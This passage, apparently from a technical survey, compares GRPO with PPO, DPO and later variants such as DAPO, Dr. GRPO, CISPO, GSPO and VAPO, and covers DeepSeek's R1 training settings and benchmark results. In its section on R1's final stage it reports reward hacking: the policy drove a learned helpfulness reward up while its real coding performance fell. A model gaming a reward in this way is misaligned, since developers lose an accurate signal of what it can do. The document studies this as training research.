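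GRPO also moves the KL penalty. In InstructGPT's version of PPO, the penalty reduces the reward at each token and so becomes part of the advantage. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, which leaves the advantages dependent on the rewards alone. For each token, the penalty is β times

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, GRPO's KL penalty for that token is 0.33 + 1.10 − 1 = 0.43, before weighting. With the two probabilities swapped, it is 3 − 1.10 − 1 = 0.90. The plain log-ratio in PPO's penalty would be +1.10 in the first case and −1.10 in the second, where the negative penalty would act as a bonus. GRPO's version is never negative, but both versions average to the KL divergence over the policy's own answers. Since GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the advantages, it still pulls the policy towards the reference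 model when all the rewards in a group are equal.

### What DeepSeekMath tested

DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through maths pretraining and SFT. The training used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The policy generated 64 answers to each question, each up to 1,024 tokens long. β was 0.04. Shao and colleagues made only one update after each batch of answers, so the clipping had no effect.

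GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2% and on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also raised the score on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, from 84.6% to 88.8%, even though the GRPO stage used only English questions. But most of the model's MATH score came from the earlier stages. The pretrained model scored 36.2% with worked examples in the prompt, and SFT added more than twice as much as GRPO did.

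In DeepSeekMath, the rewards came from a learned model, which DeepSeek trained from the pretrained maths model using labels based on whether answers were correct. The known solutions therefore influenced the policy only through the reward model's estimates. DeepSeek introduced GRPO without verifiable rewards, though people often treat the two as a single invention because R1 combined them.

Shao and colleagues also compared several training methods on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. One was rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct answers from the SFT model, and another was an online version that used correct answers from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, but the online version was clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from the SFT model. This may help explain why DeepSeek gave up its original, offline use of DPO.

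GRPO did better than online rejection sampling in the same experiment. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO scaling its updates by reward and making bad answers less likely, whereas rejection sampling reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores the rest. This is plausible, but GRPO also took its rewards from a learned model, while rejection sampling used a rule that checked the answer. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

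The best results came from a version of GRPO that scored each reasoning step. A process reward model gives a score at the end of every step, and GRPO normalises these scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This restores some of the detailed credit assignment that GRPO lost by removing the critic, but it requires a reward model that can score partial solutions.

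*DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with PPO and DPO mathematically but reports no training run with either PPO or DPO. It also gives no figures for the memory or time GRPO saved, so its claim that GRPO significantly reduces training resources rests on the method's design. That is a good argument, since GRPO has no value model to keep in memory. But as of February 2024, DeepSeek had published no evidence on whether GRPO's results matched PPO's.

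### Learned rewards and checkers

DeepSeek next described using GRPO in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), where it trained models with 16 billion and 236 billion parameters on about 40,000 coding and maths prompts. Every coding prompt came with tests. DeepSeek trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores, rather than using the results directly as rewards of 0 or 1, because some prompts had so few tests that a wrong program might pass them all.

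When DeepSeek compared the two on in-house sets of LeetCode problems, two sets in all, the reward model clearly outperformed the raw test results. Zhu and colleagues believe it was more robust and generalised better. A graded score may also suit GRPO because it can distinguish between programs in a group that all pass or all fail, whereas the raw results would give every program in such a group an advantage of zero.

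By August 2024, DeepSeek had adopted a checker for another task, writing formal proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software can verify a proof completely. The model received a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for any other output. Tülu 3 named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" a few months later.

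Xin and colleagues kept only theorems that the SFT model proved in some attempts but not in others, to avoid groups with equal rewards. This left about 4,500 theorems, and the policy wrote 32 proofs for each. DeepSeek probably trusted a proof checker as a direct reward because it has none of the coverage problems that the company had found with programming tests.

DeepSeek trained V3 with both rule-based and model-based rewards. It used rules when it could verify an answer, such as a number in a box or a program with tests. For other questions, it used a reward model that compared the answer with a reference or, for creative writing, judged it without one. To make the reward model harder to exploit, DeepSeek trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. The GRPO prompts covered coding, maths, writing, role-playing and question answering. DeepSeek published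 the GRPO formula for V3 but not the group size or the KL coefficient.

Some of V3's reasoning ability came from an internal version of R1. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train expert models for areas such as maths and code with SFT and reinforcement learning, then selected the experts' best answers as SFT data for V3. In a test on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, this kind of data raised the score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average answer length from 769 to 1,510 tokens. V3's strong maths results therefore reflect both this transfer and its own GRPO stage, and DeepSeek did not publish a test that separates their effects.

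### Better odds or new abilities

GRPO can raise a model's score by helping it solve new problems or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers try to tell these apart by having the model answer each problem many times. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K answers is correct, and Maj@K is the share for which the most common answer is correct.

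Shao and colleagues found that GRPO raised Maj@K but not Pass@K. They concluded that training had made correct answers more common without adding to the model's fundamental abilities. They thought the gain might have been limited to Maj@K because they had used a simple sampling method and only questions from the SFT stage.

Xin and colleagues reported a different result for theorem proving. On miniF2F, which contains competition problems in formal notation, GRPO raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts from 50.4% to 51.6%. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate problems, the share rose from 15.9% to 18.2%. The improvement persisted as the number of attempts grew, and they called it a genuine enhancement of fundamental capabilities. But the miniF2F gain is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because it is only 1.2 points and the stated uncertainties of the two scores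 are 0.4 and 0.5 points.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), an outside team trained the same SFT model with GRPO. The trained model did much better than the starting model when given few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. The team used DeepSeek's published group size and KL coefficient, but found DeepSeek's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ unstable and lowered it to 10⁻⁶. It also used different training problems, made only one pass through them and limited answers to 512 tokens. Because of these differences, the result doesn't refute DeepSeek's, but it does show that GRPO doesn't reliably improve performance over many attempts.

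Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a model solves problem A 60% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training, and 95% and 0.5% of the time afterwards. With one attempt at each problem, its average score rises from 31% to about 48%. With 100 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves A both before and after training, but its chance of solving B at least once falls from 87% to 39%.

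### R1-Zero

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3's pretrained model, without SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explains that human-written examples might have limited the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025. A fuller version of the report, dated January 2026, gives the training settings, the costs and a comparison with PPO.

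DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. DeepSeek measured accuracy by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the model's program against tests. It left out maths proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine.

DeepSeek used no learned reward models for these tasks, not even the process reward models that had worked best in *DeepSeekMath*. Guo and colleagues write that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek had made the opposite choice for its coding models half a year earlier. One reason for the change may be the much longer training, which gives a policy more opportunity to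 exploit a reward model's errors. Another may be better tests. For some of R1's coding data, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then removed the cases that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught incorrect ones.

The settings changed a good deal between DeepSeek's first GRPO run and R1-Zero:

| Setting | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
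|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Learned reward model | Proof checker | Answer checks, tests and format rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Maximum answer length (tokens) | 1,024 | 2,048 | 32,768, then 65,536 |

DeepSeek cut the KL coefficient, β, by a factor of 40. In PPO the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, but GRPO rescales every group's rewards to the same spread, so the three values of β are roughly comparable. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, so the penalty limited how fast R1-Zero changed but not how far it could move from the pretrained model over 10,400 updates. DeepSeek had less reason to restrain the policy because the rewards were hard to exploit and there was no chat model to preserve.

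R1-Zero's average score over many attempts at each problem on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the model's most common answer to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer, although length was not rewarded, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. Accuracy and length both jumped after update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

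Memorised problems are unlikely to explain the gain, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after V3's pretraining data ends in July 2024. That data may include paraphrased AIME 2024 problems, since AIME took place before the cutoff and DeepSeek's filter removed only matching text.

Guo and colleagues state that the pretrained model's training data contained a significant amount of reasoning text, and that some of the web pages included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They also think reinforcement learning works by picking out good solutions from those the pretrained model can already produce. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn long reasoning without an SFT stage, but not that GRPO created this behaviour from nothing.

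R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates with 32 questions each, a total of 332,800 questions including repeats. DeepSeek says that this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but its list of reasoning data for reinforcement learning contains only about 80,000. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one listed, but the report does not explain the difference.

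### The R1 pipeline

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

To train R1, DeepSeek first collected several thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero generated the solutions, DeepSeek kept the correct ones, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more conversational style. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's pretrained model on these examples. It then ran GRPO with the same kind of rewards as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because the answers were easier to read.

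The third stage was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the GRPO-trained model and kept only the correct ones, using V3 to judge answers it could not check with rules. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on all 800,000. In the last stage, it ran GRPO on a mixture of reasoning and general prompts.

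| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first GRPO stage | After second SFT | R1 (after second GRPO stage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
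| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Much of R1's ability in maths seems to have reached the final model through SFT. The second SFT stage trained the pretrained weights on 800,000 examples, and the resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME before any further reinforcement learning. GRPO was still essential, because it had trained the model that generated the examples. DeepSeek used the same examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, which it released under the R1 name but did not put through R1's GRPO stages.

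However, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on the Chinese olympiad, where R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. The pipeline's training for readability and general usefulness may have reduced some of the model's reasoning ability, though the two models also differed in training time and data.

For general prompts in the last stage, DeepSeek went back to learned rewards. It trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to score helpfulness. To build the pairs, DeepSeek had V3 judge each one four times with the order of the answers randomised. It kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that winners and losers were of similar length across the whole dataset. It trained a second model to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety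 model scored the whole response.

DeepSeek also saw clear reward hacking with the helpfulness model. In one run, the scores it gave kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, which stopped training before the problem became serious but did not solve it.

R1's final scores on chat benchmarks call for some caution for a related reason. DeepSeek created the helpfulness model's training pairs with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, and the Arena-Hard score then rose by 16.7 points. The judges were different models (V3 in training, GPT-4 Turbo in the benchmark) but had similar instructions. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose even more, so the improvement was probably not specific to that prompt. A week after R1's release, Chatbot Arena's users also ranked it joint first, with style adjusted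 for.

DeepSeek used a clipping threshold ε of 10 in the first GRPO stage, 50 times the 0.2 that OpenAI and Meta had used for PPO. If the ratio is calculated for each token, a token in a good answer can become 11 times as probable before clipping stops the update. The lower limit has no effect, because the ratio can't fall below zero. Guo and colleagues write that lower thresholds cut off the updates for many tokens and made the model worse, while higher ones risked instability. DeepSeek made 16 updates on each set of 8,192 answers, so clipping could matter here, unlike in *DeepSeekMath*. The report's formula applies the ratio to whole answers, but its discussion of clipping refers to tokens, so an outsider repeating the run would have to guess which was meant.

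Training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000, R1 for 41,000 and creating the SFT data for 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, the total is $294,000. This excludes the pretrained model, staff and the experiments on a smaller model that preceded R1-Zero. DeepSeek had reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training of V3, so R1-Zero and R1 together added about 5%. InstructGPT's PPO training took a smaller share, 2% or less.

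### DeepSeek's test against PPO

Zhu and colleagues had claimed that GRPO cost less than PPO. Xin and colleagues had claimed the same, and also "superior effectiveness". Neither group described a test. DeepSeek's evidence is in an appendix to the fuller version of the R1 report, where the two algorithms are compared on MATH. The model used was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token.

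PPO's performance depended on λ, the setting that controls how much it relies on the critic. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, which Guo and colleagues describe as the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close with λ at 1.0. They conclude that PPO can match GRPO with careful tuning, but that GRPO is more practical for large models because PPO's tuning and critic both take extra computing.

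This conclusion is narrower than the earlier claim of superior effectiveness. The experiment supports the claim that GRPO is cheaper and easier to set up, but provides little evidence that it produces better models than a well-tuned PPO. DeepSeek, which invented GRPO, ran the experiment on only one task and one model much smaller than R1. Guo and colleagues show the results as curves and do not give the other PPO settings, the number of runs or the computing time of each method. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether more tuning would have closed the remaining gap or put PPO ahead.

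The definition of the advantage helps explain why λ mattered so much. With λ at 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 positions before the end. The advantages of earlier tokens depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions directly distort training. With λ at 1, the advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction at that token (leaving aside the KL penalty). GRPO's advantage is the final score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With λ at 1, PPO therefore uses the critic mainly as a baseline, as GRPO uses the group average. The similar results suggest that the critic's more detailed predictions added little on this task.

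Guo and colleagues argue that the reward is even harder for the critic to predict when models reason at length. A model may spend 2,000 tokens on a wrong approach, then correct the error and solve the problem. To predict the reward accurately after 1,500 tokens, the critic would have to account for both the error and the chance that the model will correct it. If it accounts only for the error, it will predict a low reward, and with a low λ, PPO will penalise the tokens that led to that point even though the final answer was right.

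GRPO avoids the prediction but does not solve the credit problem, because it would reinforce the whole answer, including the 2,000 wasted tokens. It relies on comparisons across many answers. Useful steps should appear more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones, while useless steps should appear about equally often in both. The argument against critics is reasonable, but DeepSeek's published comparison doesn't test it directly, because it does not vary answer length or measure the critic's accuracy.

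Their other argument is that InstructGPT's per-token KL penalty discourages long answers. Suppose the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is 0.05 and β is 0.02. Each token then reduces the reward by 0.001, so an answer of 1,000 tokens loses 1 point, the full reward for a correct answer, and an answer of 10,000 tokens loses 10. The policy can increase its reward by writing less, even if longer reasoning would make it more accurate. At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the 10,000-token answer would still lose half a point.

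The original version of GRPO averages the KL penalty over the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer doesn't get a larger penalty just because of its length. This difference doesn't depend on the critic, since a developer could keep PPO's critic and still move the KL penalty to the loss or remove the penalty. In its appendix, DeepSeek does not include either version or say where the penalty was in its own PPO runs.

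## How other developers revised or combined the methods, late 2024 to 2025

DeepSeek named GRPO in its first report on R1, in January 2025, but left out many of the settings needed to repeat the work. Several teams that tried anyway got worse results and rewrote parts of the algorithm. Others went back to PPO and its critic, or ran DPO and reinforcement learning in the same pipeline.

Many of these teams took Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, ran reinforcement learning on maths problems without any SFT, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had scored 47% on the same test. Sharing a test makes the methods easier to compare. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and differences of a point or two mean little.

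### DAPO's repairs

In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that its first GRPO run scored only 30% on this test. The team traced the shortfall to several faults. After it corrected them all, the model scored 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. The team also released its code and its 17,000 problems, which it had rewritten so that every answer was a whole number and easy for a checker to read.

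One fault was that the policy's answers to a problem soon became nearly identical, which left little for GRPO to compare. Yu and colleagues blamed the clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the update, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Unusual ideas therefore spread slowly and habits harden quickly. DAPO uses separate limits:

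clip(ratio, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high), with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28

This raises the rare token's maximum probability only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the limit resets with each new batch of answers. Over ten batches, a token's probability could grow by a factor of up to about 12, instead of about 6. The team didn't change the lower limit because loosening it would let training push rare tokens' probabilities to zero. DeepSeek's fuller report later disclosed an ε of 10 for part of R1's training, so a low upper limit may have been one reason others couldn't match its results.

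GRPO also wastes groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and these become more common as the policy improves. DAPO keeps generating until the batch contains 512 problems that each have both right and wrong answers, a method the team calls dynamic sampling.

DAPO also changes GRPO's averaging, which gives each token in a long answer little weight. Yu and colleagues found that this failed to suppress long, repetitive or garbled answers. They divided by the total number of tokens instead:

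(1 / Σ|o_i|) · Σ_i Σ_t (token loss), in place of (1/G) · Σ_i (1/|o_i|) · Σ_t (token loss)

where |o_i| is the length of answer i.

The last fault was in the reward, which counted answers that reached the maximum length as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound but unfinished. The team first left them out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows gradually between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens. It also dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

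| Changes, each added to the ones above | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Leaving out truncated answers | 36% |
| Higher clipping ceiling | 38% |
| Gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Token-level loss | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, eight points, but it was added last, so that gain may depend on the other changes. The token-level loss added only one point, and the team valued it more for making training steadier.

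Dynamic sampling requires generating more answers per update. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns of the extra computation, whereas Yu and colleagues report little effect on total training time. These findings may not conflict, because every update in ByteDance's setup waited for the slowest answers, so the system could generate the extra ones in the meantime, and the model needed fewer updates. A system that never waits would have less idle capacity.

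### Dr. GRPO and the growth of wrong answers

R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's formula was partly responsible. Because the loss divides by an answer's length, long wrong answers are penalised less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

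Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant such as the maximum answer length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

A single correct answer among 16 now has an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87. When half the answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.5 instead of 1. A correct answer to the harder problem still gets more weight, but about 1.9 times as much rather than 3.9 times.

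With rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, the new formula directly increases p, the policy's chance of solving each problem. Apart from the effects of clipping, the original GRPO instead increases 2 · arcsin(√p), as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. It therefore weights each problem by the slope of that function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 7.1 for one that it solves 2% or 98% of the time. The extra weight may be welcome on hard problems but is harder to defend on nearly solved ones.

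On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter, which saves computing, but left accuracy roughly unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that the PPO loss in five popular open-source codebases also divides by response length, so it has the same length bias.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, *Magistral* (2025), compared normalising within each group, normalising across a small batch, and not normalising, and found no significant difference in scores or answer length. Group averages also have a bias that neither formula removes. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers is useful only when at least one is correct, and its average is then at least 6.25%. This baseline is too high, so the correct answer earns too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*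 (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without eliminating it.

Liu and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with any result on Qwen2.5 models. Across five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when given the bare question and 0.0% when given the question in R1's prompt format. They suspect that Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in pretraining. If so, some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed. They did not test the 32-billion-parameter model, but it belongs to the same family.

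### Clipping in MiniMax-M1 and Qwen3

In June 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax released M1, a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters. Early GRPO runs during its training had failed to produce long reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) traces the failure to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where reasoning changes direction. The pretrained model rarely used these words, so their ratios jumped after the first of the 16 updates MiniMax made on each batch, and clipping excluded them from the rest. MiniMax found DAPO's higher clipping ceiling less effective in this setting, although Yu and colleagues had also made 16 updates per batch.

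MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight of a token's update instead of cancelling the update. For each token it maximises

sg(min(ratio, 1 + ε)) · A · log π(token)

where sg means that training treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. Suppose the cap is 2 and a token with a positive advantage has reached a ratio of 3. PPO and GRPO would give that token no gradient. CISPO still raises its probability, with a weight of 2 instead of 3. The cap slightly biases the gradient, but every token continues to contribute.

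MiniMax's CISPO reached DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps in a test on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's data. MiniMax kept DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty and used no KL penalty. The full M1 run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, about 258,000 GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. MiniMax put the rental cost at $534,700.

Besides the problem with clipping, MiniMax found that its software for generating text and its software for training gave different probabilities for the same tokens. The reward did not rise until the company increased the numerical precision of the output layer. This kind of engineering fault can easily look like a fault in the algorithm, especially since the algorithm's ratio compares two such probabilities.

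When MiniMax later extended the maximum answer length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the ends of long answers began to turn into garbled text. Wrong answers had lengthened faster than right ones, so the late positions received mostly negative updates. MiniMax blamed the combination of GRPO's normalised advantages with the token-level loss, and partly returned to averaging by answer. Yu and colleagues had adopted the token-level loss to get rid of garbled long answers, so the best weighting seems to depend on how long the answers are and how many of the long ones are wrong.

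Alibaba's Qwen team blamed the ratio itself. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that such a ratio corrects for the difference between an old and a new policy only when averaged over many samples. GRPO has just one sampled token at each position, so the ratio adds noise, which builds up over long answers. They report that training sometimes collapsed and could not be recovered, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings.

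Their algorithm, GSPO, calculates one ratio for the whole answer y:

s = (π(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|)

GSPO's ratio for an answer is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If the probability of one token triples in a 10,000-token answer and nothing else changes, GRPO gives that token a ratio of 3, but GSPO gives the whole answer a ratio of only 1.0001. GSPO clips whole answers, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. These limits are narrow, but a 10,000-token answer can still become about 55 times as probable before it reaches the upper one.

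The change matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, or experts. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, one update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, so individual token probabilities could jump for reasons unrelated to the reward. Alibaba had previously needed to record the old policy's choice of experts and reuse it when calculating the ratios, because GRPO did not converge properly on such models otherwise. GSPO removed the need for this workaround, which took extra memory and communication.

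Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with a version of GRPO that kept the workaround and had carefully tuned clipping limits. GSPO reached higher training rewards and better scores on maths and programming benchmarks with the same amount of computing. They present these results as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. They also write that Alibaba used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models at the time, which is good evidence of adoption but doesn't show how much of those models' improvement came from the algorithm.

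GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from training as GRPO, yet the model learned faster, which seems to contradict MiniMax's diagnosis. The difference in what each method removes may explain both results. GRPO's clipping removes individual surprising tokens, including words that change the direction of an argument. GSPO removes whole answers but keeps such words in the remaining answers, and CISPO removes no tokens.

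Alibaba's explanation for GSPO's success may also be incomplete. In a preliminary test on the same 30-billion-parameter model, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a version of GSPO that used the ratio to weight updates with one that used it only for clipping. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from clipping whole answers rather than from a better correction. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a shared ratio obscures differences between tokens, and that GSPO's narrow clipping limits can slow learning.

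### Magistral's selection

Mistral combined several of these changes when training Magistral Medium. It applied reinforcement learning to an existing chat model, without using examples of reasoning from other models. Mistral removed the KL penalty, averaged the loss over all tokens in a group, normalised advantages over a small batch, raised the clipping ceiling to between 0.26 and 0.28, and dropped groups whose responses all received the same reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6% over the whole training run, but the report does not separate the effects of the individual changes.

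Mistral removed the KL penalty after finding that the policy moved far from the reference model even with the penalty in place, and it judged the memory used by a second model "unjustified". This engineering argument depends on the penalty having little benefit. Mistral supported the higher clipping ceiling with tests on a 3-billion-parameter model. The usual alternative is to reward the policy directly for keeping its probabilities spread out. In the tests, the same setting for that reward failed to stop the policy from becoming too predictable on maths problems and made it far too random on a mixture of maths and code.

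Mistral largely avoided the clipping problems by making only one update per batch. In its tests, performance fell when it split a batch into more than two updates. With a single update, the ratios differ from 1 only because the system keeps generating answers while the weights change, so some come from a slightly older policy. Alibaba split each batch into four parts and made an update on each, and MiniMax made 16 updates per batch. Their later updates on each batch therefore used answers from an outdated policy, and both companies designed their algorithms largely to address that.

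### PPO with a better critic

Other developers thought GRPO was wrong to discard PPO's critic. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), from StepFun and Tsinghua University, used ordinary PPO with a critic, a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The team set λ to 1, which DeepSeek later found in its own test to work far better than the usual 0.95. The model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500, against 47.0% and 91.6% for DeepSeek's GRPO run, and took a tenth as many training steps. The scores are practically equal. The reduction in steps is more impressive, but a step can contain any number of answers, so the amount of computing may not have fallen by as much.

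The team preferred PPO because its critic learned to give low values to repetitive text. Suppose an answer starts well, falls into a loop and gets no reward. With λ at 1, tokens written while the critic still predicted a reward of 0.6 get an advantage of −0.6, and tokens deep inside the loop, where the prediction has dropped to 0.05, get −0.05. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the part of the answer that led into the loop, whereas GRPO would spread it evenly over the whole answer.

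ByteDance released *VAPO* (2025) a month after DAPO. *VAPO* argues that methods with a critic can ultimately perform better than methods without one, if developers can train the critic well. In a long solution, one wrong step can ruin the result, and a critic can in principle identify that step. A critic can also apply what it has learned on one problem to another, whereas a group average applies only to its own prompt. But ordinary PPO scored just 5% on AIME 2024 in ByteDance's test.

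The company found two main causes. First, it had initialised the critic from a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give incomplete ones low scores, so the critic started with a large error. The second cause was the usual λ of 0.95, at which the final reward has almost no effect on most of a long answer.

VAPO therefore trains the critic alone at first, on answers from a fixed policy. After that, the critic always learns from the actual final reward, which corresponds to a λ of 1, while the policy uses a λ that depends on the answer's length l:

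λ = 1 − 1/(α · l)

The weights in generalised advantage estimation add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of later tokens that affect an advantage. Fixing λ at 0.95 makes this 20 tokens for every answer. With α at 0.05, VAPO's formula gives 50 tokens for a 1,000-token answer and 500 for a 10,000-token one. VAPO therefore still relies heavily on the critic's predictions partway through an answer, whereas *Open-Reasoner-Zero* uses the critic only as a baseline.

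VAPO scored 60.4% within 5,000 steps, ten points above DAPO on the same base model. Repeated runs gave similar results and none crashed, which is better evidence than most of these papers offer. The score depended heavily on how the critic was trained. In ByteDance's ablation, it fell to 11% without the critic's separate first stage, to 33% when the critic and the policy shared one λ, and to 45% without the adjustment for length.

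These figures show that PPO needs the repairs, but they don't isolate the value of having a critic. VAPO adopted DAPO's higher clipping ceiling and token-level loss, but also added an SFT loss on correct answers. Without that added loss, VAPO scored 54%, so a fairer estimate of its lead over DAPO is about four points, or roughly one AIME problem. Comparing the methods by training steps also leaves out the computation needed to train the critic. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions on theoretical grounds whether a critic can judge complex reasoning accurately or generalise to unfamiliar problems, though it treats VAPO's results as real progress.

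In its April 2025 report on the reasoning model Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance says it developed both the VAPO and DAPO frameworks for stable training.

Critics should help most when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, because a single reward at the end then covers far more decisions. But not all agent developers have returned to them. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of different tasks, uses GSPO, a critic-free method, in every stage because token-level ratios can become unstable over long sequences of actions. This doesn't show that a good critic would have done worse.

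### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI published its report on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as DeepSeek's on R1. The company used neither a critic nor standard GRPO. Its method, a form of online mirror descent, starts from the same formula as DPO, in which the best policy π* satisfies

r(x, y) − τ · log Z(x) = τ · log(π*(y|x) / π_i(y|x))

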